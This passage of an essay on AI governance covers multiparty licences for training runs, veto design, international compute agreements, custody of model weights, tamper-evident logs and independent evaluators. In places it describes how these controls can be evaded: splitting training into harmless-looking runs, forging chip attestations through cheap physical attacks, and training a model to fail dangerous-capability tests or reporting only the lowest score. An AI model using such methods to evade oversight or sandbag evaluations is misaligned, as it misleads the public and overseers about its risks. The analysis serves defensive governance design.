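4. The chip runs that program until it reaches the limit or the licence expires, and then stops.

The licence's expiry date is essential because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and so could block any stop signal. An owner can't gain anything by blocking a renewal, so the parties stop a run by not renewing its licence.

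*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar licences and lists resistance to physical tampering, privacy and cost among the unsolved problems. Physical tampering matters here because an owner who defeats the enclosure no longer needs anyone's signature.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rated multiparty control of training runs "speculative", meaning that there is no clear way to build it, and found no prototype. The open questions were how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory doesn't respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add.

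The rating is fair, but cryptography is not the main difficulty, since joint signatures already protect a great deal of cryptocurrency. Delay also seems a minor worry for a run that lasts months. Choosing the signatories and deciding what to do when one doesn't respond are political questions that better chips won't settle. Chips that can measure their own computation would still take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread, according to an estimate Ansari cites.

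A weaker version, which could start sooner, is for the cloud operator's scheduling software to require the institute's signature before it starts a large job. That would stop the developer from acting alone, so it is a reasonable first step if the main worry is the developer. It would help little if the operator might collude, because the operator administers the software and could remove the check.

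### What the parties consent to

A signature on a training run could authorise its start, its continuation, later changes to its software, or the release of its result. The parties need to settle these separately, because the effects of silence or a late refusal differ for each one.

| Decision | If a required party stays silent | What a late refusal can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Nothing runs | The rest of the run, if the licence needs renewal |
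| Continuing it | The run stops when the licence expires | Further training, but not use of saved checkpoints outside the system |
| Changing the software | The old rules stay in force until they expire | Future jobs under the new rules, if the parties agree to change them back |
| Releasing the result | The weights stay inside the system | Nothing, once an unprotected copy is out |

A party that consents only to the start of a run has little influence later, when it knows more about the model. Requiring the parties to renew their consent during the run solves this, but frequent renewals add work and can cause accidental halts. Suppose a 90-day run on 10,000 chips needs a new licence every week. The parties have to sign 13 times, and if one changes its mind just after signing, the run can use another 1.68 million chip-hours. Daily licences cut that to 240,000 chip-hours, but the parties have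 to sign 90 times, and the run halts if any required signatory's office closes for a day. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $480,000 a day.

Different decisions can have different approval thresholds. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design that allows for this by letting different types of update require approval from different parties. As with dual control, stopping a run should be easier than releasing the weights. One party could pause a run for a few days, a majority could restart it, and nearly all parties would have to agree before the weights leave the system.

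Changes to the rules need the strictest approval threshold. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes software for services that several organisations govern together. Members vote on changes such as new program code, and by default a proposal passes if more than half approve. They can also vote to change the voting rules. If releasing the weights requires all five parties but amending the rules requires only three, three colluders can lower the release threshold and then release the weights themselves, so the release threshold is effectively three.

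### The case for a veto

A veto is the strictest form of mutual consent, because a single refusal is enough. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. The parties' interests differ enough that a misuse one of them wants will usually harm another.
2. The party that would be harmed can recognise the misuse before it signs.
3. Nobody can do the same work without the signatures.
4. Legitimate work that the veto blocks costs less than the misuse it prevents.

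If all four premises hold, a party intent on misuse has to persuade every other party, including those with the most to lose. Each premise faces a serious objection, though some objections weaken the argument more than others.

Signatories need different interests, because one party may otherwise control several signatures. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a company that owns two of the signatories needs only one accomplice instead of two. If it owns three, it needs none, although the log will show approval from three organisations. A large customer or a shared funder can have the same influence as an owner, and a state that can give orders to two companies in its territory may control both their votes.

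Aarne and Petrie raise this problem for states. They consider giving each state several representatives who could vote independently, but expect governments to make them vote as a bloc. The rule can count parties under common control as a single party, as Simmons's schemes did with a national team. That requires regular checks on who owns, funds and employs the signatories, because a merger can remove a veto even when the software stays the same.

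*Recognising misuse.* Signers might know a job's size but not its purpose. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware can't verify who really benefits from a computation. Aarne and Petrie add that malicious use often depends on what someone does with a result, which chips can't detect. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its products or help an attacker break into them.

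More disclosure would help, but the signers may be competitors. Sastry and colleagues note that signers must know enough about a run to judge it, while some details are commercially or personally sensitive. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A developer might prove that a run stays below a computing limit without showing its program, but the proof would not address anything the signers hadn't thought to ask about.

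A developer can also divide a job into parts that each look harmless. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could pass as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each. Tracking which results feed into later jobs can catch some of this. It would work less well for an AI system made of several separately trained networks because, according to Petrie and colleagues, the chips couldn't easily detect that each network was part of something larger. They expect such AI systems to perform worse if the networks are small.

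Signers also have to know that what they sign matches what they are shown, which the signers in the Bybit theft did not. For these reasons, a veto works better on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether weights may leave a protected system, than on questions about purpose.

People can get round the signature requirement by using chips that don't have it. Millions of these already exist, and a state might build more in secret. Aarne and Petrie would deal with this through inspections, national intelligence, and registers of chips and factories. They accept that small amounts of computing would remain outside the system.

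A veto over large training runs is a reasonable safeguard against an undeclared new model, but it offers almost no protection against misuse of a stolen one. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 advanced chips as an example of what a leading developer uses for training, and it would be hard to gather that many unnoticed. Retraining an existing model, however, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in its original training, according to a source Ansari cites. On those figures, someone with stolen weights could remove a model's safeguards with fewer than 1,000 chips in the time the original training took.

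The protection may also weaken with time. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but training them did not require a single conspicuous cluster.

Requiring every party's consent can lead to deadlock. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips stop working if their rules expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version. If every party has to sign the next version and they can't agree, all the chips lock down. To prevent this, a majority could be allowed to extend the current rules.

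But under that remedy, a few parties could publicly sign stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using the old ones in some of their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips attest to which version they are running, and keeping each party's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs. They leave the details of the second idea to further research.

Blackmail is possible even when everyone agrees that a run is safe. If a run is worth $500 million to the developer and every party has a veto, any of them could demand a large share of that sum for its signature. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the other four can proceed without a lone holdout, so two parties would have to make the threat together. In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe, a state secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips, then refuses to renew everyone else's.

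Some people would welcome part of this leverage because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a party able to hold up the system could demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. Sastry and colleagues are warier, pointing out that well-intentioned vetoes have often blocked desirable progress, sometimes towards the goals they were meant to serve. No formula can separate a principled refusal from extortion, because in both cases a party withholds its signature. Requiring written reasons and putting a time limit on any refusal by a single party would at least make extortion harder to disguise.

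A veto also preserves the default, which is whatever happens when the parties don't agree. The most cautious party decides how much risk everyone takes if jobs can't run without approval, but the least cautious party decides if jobs can run until everyone agrees on a new restriction. Aarne and Petrie make this point about changes to the rules. Giving more parties a veto can therefore make a system less safe. The parties should settle the default before they argue about the number of votes.

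The second and third premises are the weakest of the four for training runs. A veto over releasing weights is easier to defend, because the question is narrower and a mistaken refusal only causes a delay. The veto still depends on keeping the weights inside a system that all the parties can trust.

### Joint international projects

Some proposals would have states build frontier AI together, so the project's founding agreement would have to settle who controls what. One is named after CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of equipment that few could afford alone. Sastry and colleagues suggest that partners in a "CERN for AI" could increase their contributions gradually while monitoring what the others contribute. A partner worried about safety could withhold its next payment.

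Withholding money gives a partner real power to refuse while the partners are still building the cluster, but much less once they have trained a model, because a missed payment doesn't stop anyone from using the weights. Sastry and colleagues say there is no widespread agreement on how to govern such an organisation, and warn that an oppressive or illegitimate government could end up controlling it.

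Belfield thinks that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has too many military uses and the risk of espionage is too high. He proposes a partnership of the United States, allied democracies and leading companies, and compares it with the F-35 fighter programme. Partners in that programme belonged to three tiers, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received, which subcontracts they could bid for and how early they got their aircraft.

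A partner's tier determines its benefits, and a partner can have early access to a model without any power to stop a training run. Under an arrangement like the F-35 program, the United States would lead and keep control, while the allies would mostly share costs and results. Mutual consent would require the founding agreement to name the decisions each ally can block, and the machines would have to enforce an ally's refusal.

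Aarne and Petrie consider looser arrangements in which rival states keep their own projects. Each bloc might be able to disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of frontier training runs or much larger deployments of existing models. They don't expect states to use the veto often. It would be meant to give lagging states some leverage to ask the leaders to slow down or share their technology. Smaller states could share one vote.

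Whether a leading state would keep to such an agreement depends on what it could gain by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model with two rival blocs. For each bloc, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first bloc to break the agreement otherwise wins with probability q, then the expected value of breaking it is W × (1 − d) × q. The agreement is stable while that is less than 1.

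With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement holds if q is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, and even a modest head start could make cheating worthwhile. The paper acknowledges that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than the model suggests. The result depends on how much a government wants to win, which outsiders cannot measure.

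Enforcing the agreement in hardware changes q in both directions. A bloc can't simply leave the agreement, because its chips will still need the other side's signatures. But a bloc that secretly defeats the controls gains a larger lead, since its rival's chips remain restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make some states unwilling to join.

They also describe a shared project that would replace national ones and carry out all frontier development. Special chips might then be most useful outside the project, to verify that nobody is running a rival project and to control how members use the finished model. Each member could receive a copy that runs only on protected chips in its own country. The other members couldn't take that copy away or see how it was used, but the member holding it couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards.

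Such a copy would protect a small member from partners who threaten to cut off its access. However, the partners could not stop that member from using the model if they later found it more dangerous than expected. The founders would have to choose between permanent access and expiring licences before they know what the model can do. Expiring licences seem safer for the first model, if no single partner can block a renewal.

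## Independent custody: an outsider holds the asset, the key or the record

If one party keeps the machines, the keys and the logs, it can ignore another party's refusal and hide what it did. Under independent custody, an outsider with nothing to gain from their misuse holds some of these instead. In the three-party example, the developer, the institute and the cloud operator might bring in a fourth organisation, which could do more or less depending on what they gave it to hold.

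| What the outsider has | What it can prevent | What it can only reveal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The chips, in its own building | Jobs and removals that it doesn't allow | Misuse hidden inside a job that it allowed |
| Seals and cameras in the operator's building | Nothing directly | Missing or replaced chips |
| The key to the encrypted weights | Decryption on machines that it hasn't approved | Which machines received the key |
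| A copy of the logs | Secret changes to past entries | What people did, if the system recorded it |

Late discovery is often good enough for chips, because officers can seize them, but it is worth much less for weights.

### How nuclear inspectors keep track

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for proposals to monitor AI hardware. It rarely holds the nuclear material it checks. The material stays with the country that declared it, and inspectors try to confirm that none has gone missing.

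The inspectors start with accounting. Suppose a plant begins the month with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 520 kg left, and the inspectors take their own measurements to check. But every measurement has an error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and at a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, an error of 0.1% amounts to 8 kg.

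Seals and cameras help to close that gap. An inspector fastens a container with a seal that should show signs of tampering if anyone opens it, and a camera in a protected case photographs the store between visits. These measures don't prevent theft, but if the seal is intact and the pictures have no gaps, the inspector can rely on the previous measurement without repeating it.

In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site and expelled its inspectors. The agency knew at once but could only report it. Other governments had nearly four years to act on the warning but didn't prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

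Both sides need to trust the monitoring equipment. The host may suspect that a camera supplied by the inspector spies on the plant, and the inspector may suspect that one supplied by the host sends false pictures. The host therefore checks that the device can't leak secrets or cause an accident, while the inspector checks that it measures correctly and seals it against later changes.

Researchers working on verifying warhead dismantlement have suggested building several identical devices and letting the inspector choose among them. For example, the host might supply ten devices, from which the inspector installs one at random and takes three others home to dismantle. The host does best by altering two of the ten, but even then it has only a 13% chance of getting an altered device installed while the inspector's three are all clean, and a 53% chance of getting caught.

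Random selection doesn't help if all ten devices have the same flaw and the inspector can't recognise it. This is a serious worry for AI hardware, since an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says several countries would have to jointly audit the hardware and software before they could be confident they had no backdoors.

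### Declared sites for AI chips

The simplest proposal for AI chips copies the nuclear inspectors' routine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Countries could start immediately if they allowed the visits. Ansari also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

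*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious arrangement, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing AI chips, gathers them into monitored facilities and tracks new ones. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues want these limits because they fear that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

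Given those limits, even a modest number of missing chips matters. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what an efficient training run gets from an H100, would take roughly 79 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred would take between nine and ten months, and a thousand would take 29 days.

Inspectors can find a gap of that size by sampling. If 100 of the 10,000 chips at a site were replicas, an inspector who tested 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Each test should make the chip run a program, because the replica servers in the alleged diversion scheme couldn't have run one.

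Undeclared chips are harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can work together on one training run. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen facilities made the most advanced class of chips in 2023, which is a manageable number to watch. Chips sold before tracking began would still have to be found by other means, such as purchase records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

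A chip could also help prove its location. A nearby server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But anyone who extracts the chip's private key could sign replies from somewhere else, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem.

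Counting chips doesn't show how they are used. Under one proposal, each site would keep a register of its jobs, and inspectors would check it by rerunning some of them in a data centre that all the parties trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and physically secure together. This would be much closer to real custody than cameras in an operator's building, because no party could start a job in a jointly secured centre just by ordering its own staff to.

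A neutral data centre has to be in some country, and that country's government could seize it. The IAEA faces the same risk with a reserve of reactor fuel that it owns and has stored in Kazakhstan since 2019. Its agreement with Kazakhstan can't physically stop the government from seizing the reserve. For a data centre, the parties could reduce this risk by keeping the key to the weights in another country. Anyone who seized the building would then get the chips but only an encrypted copy of the weights.

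### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented example of key custody is in the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A chain of digital signatures lets computers check that nobody has altered an address in transit. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes the root key signing key, which is at the top of that chain. Computers that check the signatures are set up to trust this key, so someone who stole it could make false addresses pass the check.

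ICANN, the US non-profit that manages the key, keeps it in hardware security modules at two sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, it holds a ceremony to sign the working keys for the coming months. An ICANN administrator follows a published script, an internal witness records each step, and two other employees open separate safes.

Volunteers from the internet community also attend. ICANN assigns seven to each site, and at least three must take part to activate the module. Each volunteer holds a metal key to a safe-deposit box at the site. The box contains a smartcard that helps unlock the module.

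Outsiders can watch the root key ceremony live, read the script and logs, and check the resulting signatures. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) emphasises the public ceremonies and open design. IANA (2026) reports that auditors found no exceptions when they reviewed the key for the year to November 2025, the sixteenth such result in a row. Outsiders still have to trust the manufacturer of the module that holds the key, because they cannot see inside it.

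The volunteers have less power to refuse than the ceremony suggests. In February 2020, a safe's lock failed, and ICANN postponed a ceremony until a locksmith had drilled the safe open. ICANN could have the volunteers' boxes drilled open too, since they are also on its premises. A few weeks later the pandemic stopped most travel, and several volunteers posted their metal keys to ICANN and watched by video. Normal ceremonies didn't resume until 2022 (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). The volunteers are therefore more useful as witnesses, because ICANN's staff could probably bypass them but would find it difficult to do so unnoticed.

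Witnesses also work better for this key than they would for a key to model weights. The root key makes signatures, and a false signature is useful only if someone shows it to a victim, who then has evidence of the misuse. A thief who decrypts model weights can use them without showing them to anyone.

ICANN replaced the root key for only the second time on 11 October 2026, when the new key began signing. It had made the new key in mid-2024 and published it in the root zone in January 2025 so that resolvers, the servers that look up addresses, could add it to their trusted keys. Before the change, ICANN (2026) urged resolver operators to confirm that their systems would trust the new key.

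Four days later, ICANN said that the key change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, describes two of the problems users reported: some older mail servers could no longer look up signed addresses, so emails got stuck, and one router's built-in software recognised only the old key.

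The disruption was small, but even this planned replacement, with no theft to deal with, will have taken about two and a half years by the time ICANN revokes the old key in January 2027. Earlier attempts went less smoothly. ICANN postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because some resolvers didn't seem ready, and it retired a key made in 2023 because the hardware holding it was about to lose the manufacturer's support. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) says that each key should nominally serve for five years, but the previous one was in use for eight.

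A root of trust for AI chips could be even slower to replace. Ansari describes H100 attestation as depending on keys that the manufacturer fuses into each chip and that software can't replace. Designers of such a system should plan how to replace its keys before any are stolen. The smooth change of the root key in 2026 is good evidence that its custodians are competent, but it didn't test whether they would refuse a bribe.

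### A key broker for model weights

A similar custodian could hold the key to a model's weights and release it only to approved machines. Software that does this is called a key broker. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for key brokers, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

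In the three-party example, the fourth organisation would run the broker and the cloud operator would run the model:

1. *Agreement.* The developer encrypts the weights. The developer and the custodian both sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved software and hardware. A cloud operator can't substitute its own manifest, because the broker has already recorded which one to use.
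2. *Challenge.* A program in a trusted execution environment at the cloud operator asks for the key. The broker sends it a challenge that will work only once, so nobody can reuse an answer from an earlier exchange.
3. *Attestation.* The processor signs a statement that includes the challenge, a fingerprint of the running program, and a temporary public key for that program. If the manifest requires it, the AI chip provides evidence too.
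4. *Checks.* The broker verifies that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the keys behind them, that the statement is fresh, and that the fingerprint is on the approved list. If any check fails, it doesn't release the key.
5. *Release.* The broker encrypts the model's key with the program's temporary public key. The cloud operator can pass the message along but can't read it.
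6. *Renewal.* The program has to renew its permission at agreed intervals. If permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

This protects the weights from the cloud operator. It doesn't restrict the developer, which had the weights before encrypting them, and it can't undo copies made after the key is released.

It also depends on what the approved program does. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, points out that a program with an export function still has that function after attestation. The fingerprint proves that the parties approved this program, but someone has to read the code before the parties approve it. Siddique also warns that a change in the software's state doesn't by itself prove that the machine has erased the key from memory.

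The public demonstration does not show everything promised in the standard. According to Pogorelec, it runs the broker and the model's program in one ordinary process, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the public suite pass, but they also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips. Siddique describes the suite as a self-test, not an independent certification. It can find mistakes in the broker's logic, such as a release to unapproved software, but passing it does not show that the hardware is secure.

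OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That would be better evidence, but it is the company's own account, and OPAQUE sells confidential computing, which the standard requires. One H100 is also far from a full deployment, since the 1-terabyte model in the example would need at least 13 just to hold its weights in memory.

Using a broker also creates a new target, the custodian's staff. If one employee can read the developer's key or change the approved list alone, a cloud operator needs only that employee as an accomplice. The custodian therefore needs to put its staff under dual control, or the parties can split the key among several custodians with a threshold scheme.

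### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An outsider who holds only a record can't refuse a request, but the record may make collusion much harder to hide. In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without anyone noticing. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if the cloud operator later deletes the record of a weight export from entry 50, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51.

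An operator with the only copy of the log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash in seconds, and the false log would look valid. The other parties can prevent this by regularly copying the latest hash, which is only 32 bytes long. If the institute copies it every hour, the operator can't change anything logged before the last copy without producing a different hash. The operator can still falsify events logged since then, so the copies should be frequent.

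The operator might instead keep two logs and show a clean one to the institute and another to the developer. The institute and the developer can detect this by comparing the hashes of the logs they were shown. Rivals are well suited to this check because each has a reason to expose a lie by the other or by the operator. They can compare hashes without seeing commercially sensitive entries. If engineers arrange the hashes in a tree, the operator can prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries by revealing about 20 hashes and none of the other entries.

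Web browsers already rely on logs like these. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and many of them now have to record their certificates in public logs run by several organisations. In 2015, Google found an entry in such logs for a google.com certificate it had never requested. Employees of the security company Symantec had misused their legitimate access to issue it during internal testing, and Symantec dismissed them. The company first counted 23 improper test certificates, but outsiders then found many more in the logs.

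That worked because browsers could reject certificates that weren't in the logs. A data centre needs an equivalent rule, such as one that stops the storage system from releasing the weights until the log has accepted an entry for the export. Otherwise an insider can leave the export out of the log without altering any existing entries.

OPAQUE (2026) has also announced TRACE, a format for tamper-evident records of which software an AI program ran, which policies applied and which tools an agent used. A common format would help outsiders compare records from different clouds. The press release includes no independent test of the records.

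Extra copies make a record safer but a key less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three custodians has a 5% chance of joining a coalition, independently of the others. If all three hold the record, the chance that all three would help falsify it is about 0.01%. If all three hold the complete key, the chance that at least one would give it away is about 14%. Parties should therefore copy the record widely but never give the whole key to several custodians.

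### Attacks by whoever has the machine

The key broker relies on attestations, so it fails if the cloud operator can forge one. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments that an ordinary criminal could afford.

| Attack | Reported equipment cost | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with an older type of memory |
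| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel processors with the older memory; researchers extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Newer Intel and AMD machines; researchers forged attestations, including some for Nvidia's protected AI computing |

All three attacks required physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD replied that their products weren't designed to stop such attacks, and AMD said it didn't plan to release a fix. Nvidia said that physical controls reduced the risk.

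Those replies are reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers or other users of the same cloud, because such people can't physically reach the server. The replies are much less reassuring in the three-party example, where the cloud operator owns the building and employs the technicians. The $1,000 cost of an attack is also tiny compared with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars spent training the weights.

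A stolen attestation key would defeat the broker even if its software had no bugs. The thief could use the key to sign a false statement that an approved program was running on genuine hardware, and the signature would be valid. Pogorelec makes the same point about the Weight Custody Manifest, and says that OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. Recording every attestation in a shared log might help, since a chip appearing at two sites at once would look suspicious.

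Physical custody can make up for some of this weakness. If inspectors seal the servers and independent guards control the room, a technician can't attach equipment without leaving evidence or finding an accomplice among the guards. A thief then has to defeat both the hardware and the guards. Even so, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says the confidentiality of such hardware is unlikely to hold against every state's capabilities.

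Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim to be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's equipment, because fully preventing tampering is unrealistic. That standard is sensible for counting chips or enforcing a limit on training, where the other parties still have time to respond after they find a broken seal. It is too weak when the hardware is the only thing protecting a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

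### What makes a custodian independent

A custodian is also an insider and can join a coalition, take a bribe or obey an order from its government. Adding a custodian helps only if the people it is meant to check can't easily influence it.

A secret owner can exert such influence for decades. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, many of which valued its apparent neutrality. In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it, and they read many customers' messages. The public didn't learn the full story until 2020. Being based in a neutral country is poor evidence of independence, so a custodian should disclose its owners and large creditors and let the parties inspect its equipment.

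*Funding.* In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. An auditor in that position risks losing more than its audit fee if it objects. The same would be true of a cloud company that held a developer's key for $1 million a year while selling the developer $20 million worth of computing. The custodian should sell nothing else to the parties it checks, and those parties should pay it a fixed fee in advance, regardless of what it finds. Several parties should share the cost so that none can threaten to close the custodian by withholding payment.

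A custodian also needs enough money to survive a dispute. If it goes bankrupt and stops renewing permissions, every model that depends on those permissions will stop running. The agreement should name a successor and specify how the successor will receive the key.

*Appointment.* The party under scrutiny shouldn't choose the custodian alone or be able to dismiss it at will. ICANN selects the volunteers who witness its own ceremonies, a weakness that public recordings partly offset. Countries can object to individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used that right to exclude several of the most experienced. The agency had to continue without them. A fixed term would give the custodian more protection. So would a rule that it can be dismissed only with the consent of the parties it protects and after a public explanation.

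*Jurisdiction.* An honest custodian may still have to obey a court. In 2013, US authorities investigating one customer of Lavabit, a secure email service, obtained an order for the private key that protected every customer's connection. The founder resisted, and a judge fined him $5,000 a day until he handed it over. He then shut the service down. The order eventually became public, but other governments can compel a company in complete secrecy.

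The parties should therefore ask whether any one state could compel enough custodians to release the key. The root key's volunteers come from many countries, but both sites are in the United States and ICANN is a US organisation, so a US order could cover everything needed to use the key. For weights shared by rival states, the parties could place parts of the key in different countries. A state that controls the data centre would then need help from abroad to decrypt the weights, unless it attacked the machines while they were running the model.

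## Evaluation systems: when the checker and the checked collude

An outside evaluator resembles a custodian, but it provides a judgement, which nobody can check by comparing hashes. In the three-party example, the public relies on the institute to find out whether the developer's model is dangerous, but the institute and the developer could agree to mislead the public. Someone at either organisation could also use the testing access to take or misuse an unreleased model, which may have fewer restrictions than the version customers get.

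Measures against theft can conflict with measures against collusion. If the institute lets only two employees see the model, fewer people can steal it, but fewer can notice if those two leave something out of their report.

### How a result could mislead the public

The institute could leak its questions to the developer, which could use them to raise or lower its model's score. On a test of dangerous skills, the developer wants a low score, so it could train the model to fail those particular questions. The public would then believe that a dangerous model was safe.

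The developer and the institute could also choose which runs to report. Suppose the developer may release a model only if it answers fewer than 45 of 100 dangerous questions correctly. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly has a 14% chance of passing in one run. If the institute runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 77%, although the reported score is genuine. To prevent this, the institute can publish the number of runs in advance and record every run in a log that other parties copy.

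Softened findings are harder to prove. An evaluator might write that it found no evidence of a problem when it barely had time to look. It may do this without any agreement, because it hopes the developer will invite it back. Offering immunity to the first party to confess wouldn't help in that case, because there is no collusion to confess, so the evaluator needs different incentives.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

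Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test a change in incentives. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. That was less than it cost to take the readings at most plants, so some auditors were presumably making numbers up.

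The rules already included safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who cheated. But rotation had little chance of working because the next auditor also depended on the plant for payment.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four parts:

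1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random sample of the readings. Auditors knew that the chance of a back-check was 20%.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, as measured by the back-checks.

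Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests the improvement came from the incentives and not from picking more honest people.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This is unusually good evidence for an audit reform because it shows a change in the harm itself as well as in the paperwork.

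The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, and they caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

### What AI evaluation could copy

A common pool is the easiest part to copy because it works even with few evaluators. Developers could pay into the pool in proportion to their spending on compute, and an independent board could pay evaluators a fee fixed in advance. But evaluators also need developers to give them access to models. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, accepts no payment for this work, although companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and tokens. A developer could still punish an unwelcome report by withdrawing that access. The pool therefore also needs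 a rule that a developer can't drop an evaluator without the board's consent.

Back-checks could also work. A second team would rerun some of the tests on the same version of the model, using the recorded settings. Two honest teams may still get different results, because more skilled testers can get more out of a model. The second team should therefore try to reproduce the recorded result before asking whether a better test would have found more.

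The 20% back-check rate suits auditors who write many reports. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, and if it falsified all 15 reports, it would have a 96% chance of at least one back-check. An AI evaluator that wrote two reports a year and falsified both would have only a 36% chance. With so few evaluations, it makes sense to check every important one. The second team should work in the same protected environment as the first, since giving it a separate copy of the model would create another opportunity for theft.

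Paying for accuracy is harder, because nobody may know how dangerous a model is until it causes harm. A fund could still reward evaluators whose results others can reproduce, provided it doesn't penalise a team for finding something the others missed.

Random assignment depends on having many qualified auditors, but few organisations evaluate frontier models, and they specialise. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe Irregular as a specialist in cybersecurity and Apollo Research as a specialist in scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If only one or two organisations can do a particular test well, choosing between them at random changes little. A public body could choose the evaluator instead, which would at least take the choice away from the developer.

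### The FrontierMath dispute

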